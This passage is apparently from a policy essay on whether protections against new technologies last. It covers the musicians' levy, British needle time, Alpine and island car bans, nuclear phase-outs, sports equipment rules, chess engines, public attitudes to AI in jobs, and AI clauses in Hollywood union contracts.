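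The quarrel also exposed a flaw in the levy. Companies owe it only on recordings made under the union's contract, so they can avoid it by not hiring the union's musicians. In 1951 Petrillo got television networks to agree that producers would pay the fund 5 per cent of a programme's budget before hiring any musicians. By 1955, Berliner writes, 80 per cent of these programmes were using recorded library music from overseas. A levy of this kind makes the protected workers more expensive than their substitutes, and it would raise nothing from music that AI generated without session players.

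### Is the fund durable or hollowed out?

The fund passes the 25-year test as a protection for free live music. It has paid for concerts since 1949, and in the year to April 2025 it supported 4,728 concerts with grants averaging just under $1,000. About a quarter were in centres for the elderly, and many others were in parks and schools. Local sponsors often share the cost and would presumably have put on some of these concerts anyway, but probably not most. The number of people who benefit is less clear, because the latest annual report estimates an audience of nearly two million, while the tax filing for the same year gives 819,200.

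The fund gave musicians' livelihoods weak protection from the start. Radio stations paid their staff musicians $10.75 million in 1949, more than four times what the fund received in an average year of its first decade. Leiter reports that radio employment declined after that, and the fund did nothing to stop it. Its grants in the year to April 2025 came to $4.57 million, which, adjusted for inflation, is less than theatre musicians earned in two days in 1929.

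The levy is best described as a small, durable protection that has lost part of its effect. It supports about a third as many concerts as in the 1950s, and its future depends on very few people. Three companies provide about 97 per cent of the money. *The Viability of the American Federation of Musicians in the 21st Century* (Weissman, 2019) reports that the union's membership has fallen by more than 75 per cent since the 1980s. If the companies no longer needed union musicians, they would have little reason to renew the agreement.

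A levy on the technology can therefore help a protection last, but it is neither sufficient nor essential. The levy gave the fund an income that could recover with the industry, which a union paying for concerts out of its members' dues would have struggled to match. But the first fund had the same source of money and lasted only until Congress outlawed the way the union ran it. Federal meat inspection has lasted since 1906 on public money.

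### British needle time

Britain limited the broadcasting of records instead. In 1934 a court ruled that record companies could charge for playing their records in public, and the companies set up Phonographic Performance Limited to sell licences. Its agreements with the BBC capped the hours of commercial records that the BBC could broadcast, and these hours became known as *needle time*. Both the record companies and the Musicians' Union had reasons to support the cap. The companies feared that people would not buy music they could hear free on the radio, and the union wanted work for its members.

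In the early 1960s the BBC could play records for only a few hours a day across all its national stations. It filled much of the remaining time with its own orchestras and dance bands, and invited pop groups to perform in its studios. The Beatles played on BBC radio dozens of times between 1962 and 1965. The limit on needle time therefore protected regular paid radio work, which the American fund never did.

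It also kept listeners from hearing the records they wanted. From 1964, pirate stations on ships off the coast played records all day and attracted millions of listeners. Parliament acted against the pirates in 1967, and the BBC negotiated more needle time for its new pop station, Radio 1. When commercial radio began in 1973, its stations soon pressed to play more records too. In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, Britain's competition authority, recommended ending the limits, and the Broadcasting Act 1990 let stations play as many records as they liked if they paid for them.

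Needle time lasted about half a century, so it was durable by the 25-year test, but little of it remains. The American fund has outlived it, though it has protected much less. Listeners and broadcasters had a reason to oppose needle time every day, whereas the American levy cost record buyers a few cents at most, and Leiter reports that record prices did not rise when it began. By the 1980s British record companies also knew that radio play helped sell records, so they had less reason to limit it and more reason to charge for it.

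## What it costs to go without the technology

The contrast between British needle time and the American record levy suggests a simple alternative to the explanations tested so far, which is that a protection lasts only as long as people lose little by going without the technology. Other cases fit this explanation too. Much of the early American wilderness had little timber worth cutting, and scientists did not challenge the 14-day limit on embryo research while nobody could grow an embryo that long.

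Going without a technology can cost a place three different things:

- *Income forgone* is what people could have earned or saved by using the technology themselves.
- *Loss to a competing jurisdiction* is the business, investment or people that move to a place where the technology is legal. This is the cost that governments competing over AI worry about most.
- *Dependence* is the need to rely on others who use the technology, and so to accept their prices and decisions.

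A place can suffer one of these without the others. European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops, for example, but they depend on imported modified soya to feed their animals.

### Cars on Mackinac Island and in Graubünden

Mackinac Island, in Lake Huron, and the Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars within about two years of each other. Mackinac still bans them, but Graubünden ended its ban after 25 years.

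Horse-drawn carriages had been showing tourists around Mackinac Island, Michigan, for more than thirty years when the first cars arrived from the mainland. A group of carriage men petitioned the village council against the "dangerous horseless carriages" that frightened their horses. The council banned cars on 6 July 1898, according to Mackinac Island Tourism Bureau's *History of Cars on Mackinac Island*. The state park added its own ban a few years later. The park covers about 84 per cent of the island, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How America's Forgotten Second National Park Lost Its Federal Status*, so the council could not open most of the island to cars by repealing its own ban.

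The ban has exceptions. The journalist Johnson reports that the city and the park give permits for construction vehicles, tractors and utility trucks, and the island has an ambulance and fire engines. The ban is much easier to live with because the islanders keep the motor vehicles they would miss most.

Graubünden, in the Alps of eastern Switzerland, is the country's largest canton by area. Its government banned cars from every road on 17 August 1900, according to the Institut für Kulturforschung Graubünden's *GR 2025*. Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018) quotes the official reason, which was that foreign car owners had endangered and annoyed other road users in the Engadine valley. Visitors had to leave their cars at the border or hire horses to pull them.

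At first the residents of Graubünden gave up very little under the car ban. Nearly all the motorists were rich outsiders, and local communes had to maintain the gravel roads. The historian Simon Bundi explains in Steiner (2025), *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*, that the canton was Switzerland's most sparsely populated but had a long road network, and people doubted that so few taxpayers could afford to make it fit for cars. The canton had also just invested heavily in the Rhaetian Railway, which did not want competition from the roads. Hauliers feared for their living, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*. Even many resorts supported the ban, because they thought guests from Hamburg or London came for the quiet, according to Landwehr (2024), *Graubünden*.

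In October 1907 the voters emphatically rejected a law that would have opened some roads to cars. A 1911 law went further than the original ban by covering lorries and motorcycles and stopping the government from issuing permits, according to a motoring paper of the time archived by the classic-car magazine Zwischengas.

The First World War made the car ban a hardship for residents. The army took most of the horses, which made moving goods much more expensive, according to Documentation Library St. Moritz's *Petrol*. Lorries had to bring in food, and doctors demanded cars to reach patients in remote valleys. People also became less afraid of motor vehicles, because the army drove them on the mountain roads every day without much trouble. In 1919 the federal post office, which did not have to obey a cantonal ban, started a bus service from Reichenau to Flims. Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert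 des Automobils* notes that many residents first encountered motor vehicles as post buses. By then the resorts had begun to fear losing guests to places that allowed cars.

Accounts differ on how often the canton voted. Landwehr counts nine cantonal votes and one federal vote, which probably explains why other writers speak of ten. Swissinfo says voters rejected any relaxation nine times, but this cannot be right. In March 1921 the canton allowed cars for doctors, fire brigades and a few other occupations, according to Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925*, and in June 1923 the voters approved a trial opening of some roads. The trial expired at the end of 1924. After another vote on 18 January 1925 the full ban applied again, and on 21 June, 52 per cent voted to end it.

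Some people suspected that the government had chosen a date in June because farmers opposed to cars would be up in the mountains with their cattle. The result was so narrow that their absence may have decided the vote, but it probably did not decide the fate of the ban, because a new article in the federal constitution already let the national government open roads needed for through traffic.

### Why the costs differed

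Graubünden's passes connect northern Europe with Italy, so its car ban obstructed drivers passing through, who could complain to the national government. Mackinac Island has no through traffic. It also has fewer than 600 year-round residents to supply, while Graubünden had to supply some 150 valleys.

Tourism made the largest difference. Hotels in Graubünden competed with hotels elsewhere in the Alps that guests could reach by car. Visitors to Mackinac have to take a ferry whatever the rules are, and the island is small enough to explore on foot, by bicycle or in a carriage. As cars filled the mainland, a place without them became more unusual. Steve Brisson, the director of Mackinac State Historic Parks, puts the ban "truly at the top" of the reasons the island is special. The ban now attracts visitors, so abolishing it might cost the island more income than keeping it does. Zermatt, a Swiss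 resort at the end of its valley, also keeps ordinary cars out of the village.

Being an island was not enough to keep cars out of the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island. It banned them in 1908, when it had only seven. The government relaxed the ban in 1913, but after an outcry it let each school district vote, and by one estimate 90 per cent of those who took part wanted to keep cars out. The government then let districts petition to admit cars. For a few years drivers had to have their cars towed across the districts that still refused them. By 1919 the ban had ended throughout the province. The island had no through traffic from elsewhere, but it was a farming province where people regularly had to travel and move goods over long distances.

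These cases support the rival explanation. Graubünden is the best of them because the burden of going without cars changed, both in size and in who bore it, while the canton and its voting system stayed the same. Before 1914 the burden fell mostly on foreigners, who had no vote. By 1925 it fell on patients, shopkeepers and hotel owners. The railway still gained from restrictions and kept some of them. After 1925 the canton continued to ban vans and lorries from valleys that trains served. Graubünden had 136 passenger cars at the end of 1925 and has about 126,000 now.

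### Austria's unused reactor

Countries that rejected nuclear power gave up much more. Austria had finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when the government asked voters on 5 November 1978 whether to start it up. They voted against it by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Some may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost.

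In December 1978 Parliament banned nuclear power plants by statute. Supporters of the plant kept trying to overturn the ban, and the owners kept the plant ready for use until another attempt in Parliament failed in 1985. The Chernobyl disaster followed a year later. In 1999 Parliament put the ban into a constitutional law, which it can change only with a two-thirds majority. The ban is still in force 48 years after the referendum, so it meets the 25-year test for durability.

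Going without nuclear power was easier for Austria than it would have been for most countries. Rivers supply about 60 per cent of its electricity, and no household or factory relied on the Zwentendorf plant, because it had never run. The country still lost the billions of schillings it had spent on the plant. It also built a power station nearby at Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019.

Austria's ban keeps reactors out of the country but only partly prevents it from relying on nuclear power, because it trades electricity with neighbours that run reactors. Austrian suppliers have to account for the origin of the electricity they sell, but they can do this with certificates from renewable plants. A customer's bill can therefore show no nuclear power even though electricity from a Czech reactor can still enter the Austrian grid. The ban does not protect Austrians from an accident at a reactor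 across the border. Austria also challenged British state aid for a new reactor in the EU's courts, and lost.

### Germany and Belgium in the same energy crisis

Germany and Belgium passed phase-out laws within a year of each other, and both had reactors left when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Germany's law of 2002 gave its reactors an average working life of about 32 years. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended this by an average of 12 years, partly because nuclear power was cheap to keep and produced little carbon dioxide. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel's government then shut eight of Germany's 17 reactors, and that summer Parliament voted by a huge majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. Going without nuclear power was no cheaper in 2011 than in 2010, and if anything it was more expensive, because Germany would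 need replacements sooner. The idea that countries give up a technology when doing so is cheap therefore cannot explain the 2011 decision, when fear of an accident outweighed the cost.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that closing nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident cost Germany €3–8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, and early deaths from air pollution made up the largest part of the cost. The estimate depends on the value one puts on those lives and on avoiding a nuclear accident, but they concluded that no reasonable view of the accident risk would justify the closures.

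When Russian gas stopped flowing in 2022 and electricity prices soared, Chancellor Olaf Scholz postponed the closure of Germany's last three nuclear reactors by three and a half months, to 15 April 2023. In 2023 Germany imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in two decades, mainly because power from abroad was often cheaper than running its own coal and gas plants. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the nuclear exit a serious mistake, but his coalition did not agree on a plan to restart the reactors, and their owners are dismantling them.

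A 2003 Belgian law banned new reactors and required the seven existing ones to close after 40 years, between 2015 and 2025. By 2015, parliament had already given the three oldest another ten years. In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035. Their owner, the French company Engie, had been preparing to close them. To get Engie to change its plans, the state had to take half of the ownership and accept responsibility for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion from the company.

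On 15 May 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, and lifted the ban on new reactors. The law had lasted 22 years, three short of the 25-year test. It still had lasting effects, because five of the country's seven reactors closed between 2022 and November 2025, two of them after the repeal. The remaining two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, have permission to run for another nine years.

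The two countries' different dependence on nuclear power explains much of the outcome. Reactors supplied about half of Belgium's electricity in 2021 but only about 6 per cent of Germany's in 2022, so Germany had much less to lose by closing its last reactors.

Politics also made a difference. Green ministers ran energy policy in both countries, but the German Greens had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, and closing the reactors was one of their founding aims. The companies that might have fought for the reactors had little reason to, because Germany had agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, and by 2022 they had spent a decade planning for closure. In the summer of 2022 most Germans told pollsters they wanted to keep the reactors running for longer, but no organised group wanted this as much as the Greens wanted closure.

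### How a rejected technology stays expensive

How much people lose by going without a technology also depends on earlier decisions about it. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied why many countries held back nuclear power even though it could have saved money and lives. Korzekwa (2023) sets out the lessons in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and warns that some are speculative.

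Public attitudes and enforceable rules reinforced each other. Public alarm about safety led to strict regulation, and building a plant outside the rules then became unthinkable for any company that cared about its reputation. According to Korzekwa, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build in the United States.

Opposition also slowed down learning. Manufacturers usually get better at making something the more of it they make. Until about 1970 each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction. In symbols, the cost after a total capacity *n* is

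*C*(*n*) = *C*₁ × *n*^(−*b*),

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast builders learn. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After four doublings a plant costs 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of what it cost at the start. If protests stop the building after one doubling, it still costs 80 per cent, nearly twice as much. Fewer plants also meant fewer small experiments with new designs.

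If this is right, the explanation that protections last when people give up little by going without the technology partly confuses cause and effect. A country that blocked reactors in the 1970s can now say that it gives up little, because new reactors cost too much anyway, but they may cost too much partly because so many countries blocked them. Similarly, more than a century without cars on Mackinac Island created a tourist trade that depends on not having them, so the island now gives up less by keeping them out.

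The argument probably overstates the influence of opponents of nuclear power. Costs also rose in France after 1970, though more slowly, even with strong state support for nuclear power. High interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand, and larger, more complicated plants also contributed. Some of the extra spending bought safer reactors. The tenfold figure is best treated as an upper estimate of what regulation added.

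Korzekwa also writes that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, but much of the benefit would be better public health, which no company can charge for. Regulators have little reason to support the switch either, because people blame them for approving a plant that fails but hardly ever for refusing one that would have been safe. A country can therefore lose a great deal by going without a technology while no company or official has a strong reason to campaign for it.

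### Cheap protections that failed and costly ones that lasted

The growing difficulty of going without a technology explains fairly well when a protection will come under attack, but it is a poorer guide to whether the protection will survive. Pressure on Graubünden's ban grew after the army took the horses, and Belgium and Germany both reconsidered their closures within months of the invasion of Ukraine.

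Some protections failed even though they would have cost very little. English framework knitters asked Parliament for a law against shoddy stockings, which would have made some stockings slightly more expensive, and Parliament refused. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 required fairly little of mill owners, but hardly anyone enforced it.

The American review boards that hold back vaccine trials on deliberately infected volunteers are the clearest case of a protection that lasted despite very large losses. Korzekwa estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet the first such trial for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

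The estimate may be too high, because researchers would have needed time to prepare a safe dose of the virus, and a trial on healthy young volunteers would not have shown how well a vaccine protected older people. But even a much shorter delay would have done serious harm. Russia and China meanwhile approved vaccines before they had results from large trials. Western governments therefore also risked falling behind competitors, but they kept their rules.

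People in Graubünden knew when they were waiting for a doctor who had no car, and they could vote. Hardly anyone who died of covid could have known that an earlier vaccine would have saved them, and it is unclear whether the vaccine makers would have earned much more by finishing two months sooner. But doctors and ethics boards had a professional duty to protect the trial volunteers and knew exactly who they were.

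## Activities valued because a person does them

People lose nothing by going without a technology they would turn down anyway. Spectators at a swimming race don't want motorboats in the lanes, although motorboats are faster. A swimming race is a *human-valued domain*, an activity that people want done by people even when a machine could do it as well or better.

Some notation makes this more exact. Let *V*(*q*, person) be the value somebody places on a result of quality *q* when a person produced it, and *V*(*q*, machine) the value of the same result from a machine. The difference,

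*H* = *V*(*q*, person) − *V*(*q*, machine),

is what human involvement is worth to them in itself. If the machine improves and reaches a higher quality *q*′, they will still want a person as long as *H* is greater than *V*(*q*′, machine) − *V*(*q*, machine). A lower price works against *H* in the same way as higher quality. *H* also varies between people, so an activity may be human-valued for some of them and not for others.

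People still do a lot of work for which *H* is zero, because machines are worse at it. English labourers kept threshing barley and oats by hand because early machines could not do it profitably, and farmers had no other reason to prefer a person. Workers may also defend a job because it pays them. One way to separate this motive from the others is to ask whether they would still object if they were still paid in full. Many cinema musicians in 1929 would probably have missed playing as well as the wages, so the two motives can occur together.

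### If a machine produced the same result

One way to identify activities valued because a person does them is to ask what would be lost if a machine produced exactly the same result. Someone who buys a cheap towel would lose nothing. Someone who receives a letter of condolence would lose the knowledge that a friend had spent an evening thinking about them. If a machine solved a crossword, only the person who would have solved it would lose anything, since nobody else needs the answers.

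The economist Alex Imas expects human involvement to become scarce and valuable as AI automates more of the economy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human took part. This sector can support jobs only if customers care about human involvement, because they have no reason to prevent a loss that falls on the worker alone.

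In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested something close to the thought experiment. Participants designed small computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games without human help. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play each improved game instead of a basic one, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers revealed each game's designer to only some of the buyers.

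In the first of three studies, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who designed each game and 6.0 cents when they did. The difference implies a value of 0.8 cents for *H*, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *H* would have had to exceed 6.8 cents for buyers to prefer the human games.

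The designers did stand to lose something. About 81 per cent were at least moderately proud of their games, and most would have paid to do the task rather than skip it. Those who had watched the AI design a game were slightly less proud of the next game they designed themselves. This fits an economic model in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), in which inventing a machine can make work less meaningful even at firms that never adopt it.

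The experiment is weaker evidence about handmade goods, because the human designers also used AI to write the code. Buyers also knew nothing else about the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt the result extends to music or books, where fans follow particular artists.

### The polyurethane swimsuits

In sport, spectators and competitors both care who or what produces the result. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, a swimmer who only wanted to reach the other end of the pool could walk round it. Limits on equipment are among these obstacles, so removing them can change what the winner has achieved.

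In February 2008 Speedo launched a racing suit with polyurethane panels, and rivals followed with suits made entirely of polyurethane. The material keeps water out and helps swimmers float, as DW explains. Swimmers set 108 world records that year, according to SGB Media.

The international swimming federation, then called FINA, first tried to control the suits one by one. In May 2009 it reviewed 348 of them from 21 manufacturers, rejected 10 and asked for changes to many others, according to RNZ's *FINA bans record-setting swimsuits* (2009). On 24 July its congress in Rome voted overwhelmingly for an American proposal to allow only textile suits, which could cover men from the navel to the knee and women from the shoulders to the knee.

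The ban started on 1 January 2010, so swimmers could still wear polyurethane at the world championships in Rome in the summer of 2009. They set 43 world records, according to Infobae's *FINA Championships Close* (2021). The congress had voted for the ban before these races, so the Rome records cannot have prompted it. The records set in 2008 are a likelier reason.

The German swimmer Paul Biedermann welcomed the ban but complained that, because of the delay, people would credit the suits for everything the athletes achieved in Rome. He then broke two world records there, and his record for 400 metres freestyle lasted until 2025. FINA kept all of the more than 250 records from the period when swimmers wore the suits. Swimming World reports that it rejected proposals to list them separately or restore the earlier record times. Swimmers in textile suits therefore had to beat times that others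 had set in faster suits.

Delegates had also voted for "textiles" before anybody had defined the word, the Daily Herald reported. FINA (2009) asked a group of scientists to define it, and one of the resulting tests was permeability. Textile World's *The Rupp Report* (2009) gives the limit as more than 80 litres per square metre per second, usually with the fabric stretched by 25 per cent. A laboratory can measure this, whereas FINA's general rule against any swimsuit that "may aid" speed is hard to apply literally, because almost any close-fitting suit is faster than baggy shorts.

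The congress also turned the swimsuit rules into by-laws that FINA's governing bureau could update. The bureau can keep the ban effective by responding to new fabrics without waiting for another congress, but this small group of officials could also relax the limits later. The ban is not yet 17 years old, so it is too young for the 25-year test.

### Recumbent bicycles

An older example comes from cycling. On 7 July 1933 the Frenchman Francis Faure beat the record for the distance cycled in an hour, which had stood at 44.247 kilometres since 1914. He rode a Vélocar, a low recumbent bicycle built by Charles Mochet, on which the rider leans back with his feet in front of him.

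The University of Houston's *Bike Variations* describes the uproar when Faure, a second-category rider, began beating some of the best cyclists in the world on a recumbent bicycle. At 25 miles an hour, a cyclist uses about 85 per cent of his energy to push through the air, and a recumbent exposes less of the rider to the wind. The cycling federation, the UCI, appointed a commission, which defined a racing bicycle by measurements such as the distance from the seat to the pedals. Recumbents did not fit the definition, so the UCI moved Faure's record to a special category, and Mochet appealed and lost.

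The UCI has kept recumbents out of its races since 1934, so the exclusion meets the 25-year test. The latest guide to its equipment rules (UCI, 2026), which applies from September 2027, still says the regulations "assert the primacy of man over machine".

Critics suspected commercial motives because manufacturers of ordinary bicycles gave the UCI much of its support. Online Bicycle Museum's *1934-1936 Mochet Velo-Velocar* claims that the UCI would not have dared to exclude a bicycle made by a large firm such as Peugeot, which could have gone to court. This is speculation, but the makers of ordinary bicycles did gain from the rule and had a reason to defend it.

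### Why sports federations can enforce their limits

A federation decides who may enter its races and which times count as records. If a swimmer wears a banned suit, officials can bar her from starting or disqualify her, so she gains nothing by wearing it. In contrast, a power-loom owner in India who weaves a reserved sari can still sell it. Sports officials also know where and when competitors will appear, whereas India's loom inspectors have to search for offenders.

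The limits are also easier to accept because they apply only to competition, so the faster technology remained available to people who wanted it. Heine notes in *Riding the First Recumbent* that recumbents were quite popular in the mid-1930s with French touring cyclists, who did not care what the UCI thought. Enthusiasts later founded an association that keeps records for any vehicle powered only by its rider. By about 2010 its hour record was 90 kilometres, while riders on conventional bicycles were covering between 50 and 60.

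Many critics call the rules arbitrary. Bussey (2020), in *The Rules*, finds few guidelines more ambiguous than the UCI's requirement that bicycles respect the "spirit" of the sport. Cycling Weekly's *Bending the (UCI) rules* ranks a rule about saddle position as the worst of several it considers unfair or unnecessary. The UCI has also reversed a rule it introduced in 2000, which required hour-record riders to use equipment like that of Eddy Merckx, who set the record in 1972. In 2014 it allowed modern track bicycles again.

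Riders need some common limit on the distance between seat and pedals if the result is to depend mainly on them, just as runners need to agree on the length of a race. The critics are right that nothing in the nature of cycling fixes that distance, and the need for a limit does not justify every detail of the rule. A rule that gives some riders an advantage because of their build, or mainly protects a manufacturer, undermines the fairness it is supposed to secure.

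### Chess after the engines

Chess is a harder test than swimming because a chess engine makes legal moves, and better ones than any person, whereas a motorboat does not swim. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines have become much stronger since.

Human chess competition has continued. In May and June 2026, leading players met in Oslo for Norway Chess, which had equal prize funds for its open and women's events, according to FIDE's *Kong Xiangrui and Savitha Shri B crowned Asian Individual Champions* (2026). The rules of such tournaments forbid help from an engine, and officials can check players for phones. Spectators evidently want to see which moves people find on their own under pressure, and which mistakes they make.

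Correspondence chess, by contrast, lets players use computers freely and gives them days or weeks for each move, as The Spectator explains. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written by a player, describes how exciting and competitive the game was before strong engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points. In the 34th world final, which began in December 2024, 54 per cent of the games had finished by the federation's 2026 congress, and all of those were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Drawn games may finish sooner than decisive ones, so the final proportion of draws could be lower.

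The comparison suggests that a rule against engines helped to keep chess a contest between people. However, people still play correspondence chess even though it allows engines. Tani reports that entries are stable overall and that preliminary-round entries are 23 per cent higher than in 2025. Some people apparently enjoy analysing positions with an engine even when they can hardly ever win.

### Which occupations people want kept human

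Most work, unlike sport and chess, is not a game. The largest study of which jobs people want to keep human is *Performance or Principle* (2025), by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to the census on characteristics such as age and gender. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated occupations from a list of 940 twice, first considering today's AI and then an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They also answered questions that measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

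The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with today's AI and 58 per cent with a superior AI, so much of the initial resistance was about performance. About 12 per cent of occupations, or roughly 113, stayed off limits on moral grounds. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the repugnance scores, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy had the highest score listed, at 5.91. Childcare workers scored 5.86, couples and family therapists 5.64, administrative judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52, while file clerks scored only 2.17.

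Each participant rated ten occupations on average, so each occupation received only about 25 ratings. If individual answers typically varied by two points, the margin of error for one occupation would be about 0.8 points either way. The gap between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the top five.

People probably also refuse machines for different reasons. Even if a machine could give the same sermon or comfort a child in the same way, people might feel that the care was missing. They may want a human judge so that somebody can answer for the decision. Both cases fit the definition of a human-valued domain, but a human who merely signs off on the machine's work might satisfy some people when the work is judging, and hardly anyone when it is preaching or comforting a child.

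Friis and Riley also found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to be better paid and employ more white workers and women than average. They warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality. Participants may have found it easier to see dignity in high-status work. They were not simply defending their wages, since they did not judge their own jobs.

Answering a survey takes as little effort as signing the musicians' coupons against canned music did. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that people ruled out AI replacing artists, among other occupations, on moral grounds, yet Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers would not pay extra for a human designer. The two results are compatible if people object to replacing artists in general but judge a one-minute game only by how much fun it is.

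Some evidence suggests that moral objections affect behaviour. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, found that most people did not oppose the uses of AI they were asked about. Most of those who did object said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. In a later version of the work, people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42 per cent less, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). Their convictions came up to 573 days before the behaviour, so they probably did not adopt them just to justify avoiding AI.

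### Does the refusal weaken with use?

Riley cautions that people may answer differently once automation affects them. He expects some to become less comfortable with it, but familiarity could also make them more comfortable. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, and people who feared losing fulfilment wanted less. The link with prior use is only a correlation, since people who like automation are more likely to try it.

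*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about therapy-like conversations. In a trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could say yes to both.

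| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Talking to AI about personal matters made people more willing to do so again, while a month of using it for other things changed almost nothing. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to the stranger. The effect also held among people who had originally asked for a human.

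After a month of personal conversations with an AI, 72 per cent would still choose a human. The researchers measured what people said they would do, and the final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so those who disliked the daily chats may have dropped out. Talking to an AI about a bad week is also a much smaller step than accepting AI as a replacement for therapists. Still, the shift appeared within only four weeks in one of the areas where Friis and Riley found the strongest moral refusal.

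General attitudes toward AI have moved in different directions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found that their dependence on AI rose slightly while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. But Gallup (2026) reports that Americans, especially young adults, became more sceptical of AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

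People can also use AI more without accepting its authority. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of American adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the latest survey. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

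## Protections against AI adopted so far

Some of these preferences have already become rules. Since 2019, American cities have barred their police from using facial recognition, film unions have negotiated limits on AI, states have reserved psychotherapy for licensed people, and courts have refused copyright to works without a human author. An authors' association and a music service have begun to label work by who or what made it. The oldest measure, San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, will not be 25 years old until 2044, so none of them can count as durable yet. But the conditions that helped or harmed older protections give some idea of which are likely to last.

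### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. The contract that ended the strike has an article on generative AI, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces in full.

Under this article, AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. Text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns pay and credit. A company that gives a writer an AI-generated script must disclose that AI generated it and pay the writer as if the script did not exist. If a studio generates a screenplay and hires somebody to rewrite it, that writer gets at least the minimum fee for a whole screenplay, plus the extra payment due to writers who start from nothing, and the AI draft cannot reduce the writer's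 credit. Companies also cannot require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, and writers need the company's consent to use one.

In its summary of the deal, the union said that AI can't write or rewrite literary material, but the contract's article on AI is narrower. It does not forbid a studio from generating a script with AI and filming it without hiring a writer. If a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the result counts as the writer's own work, however much of it the AI produced. The contract protects writers' pay, credit and choice of tools, but it does not assure audiences that a person wrote the dialogue.

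The WGA's 2026 contract runs until 1 May 2030. It keeps all the 2023 terms (WGA, *Know Your Rights*, 2026) and adds a duty for companies that license scripts to an outside firm for AI training. They must notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal, including payment to writers, "if any" (official text, WGA, 2026). They do not have to pay writers or get their consent. The duty applies only when the outside firm is training a commercial system open to the public, so a studio that trained a system for its own use would not have to notify the union.

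Breaches are hard to detect because a writer who receives a script cannot easily tell whether a machine wrote it. The union relies on the companies' disclosures, on meetings it can request twice a year and on members' reports of what they see at work. Studios have many employees, so a company that routinely concealed AI scripts would risk being exposed by its own staff.

### Actors, replicas and synthetic performers

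The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023. Its contract that year regulated digital replicas of performers' voices and likenesses. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer owns the replicas it makes from an actor's work, but cannot use them without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

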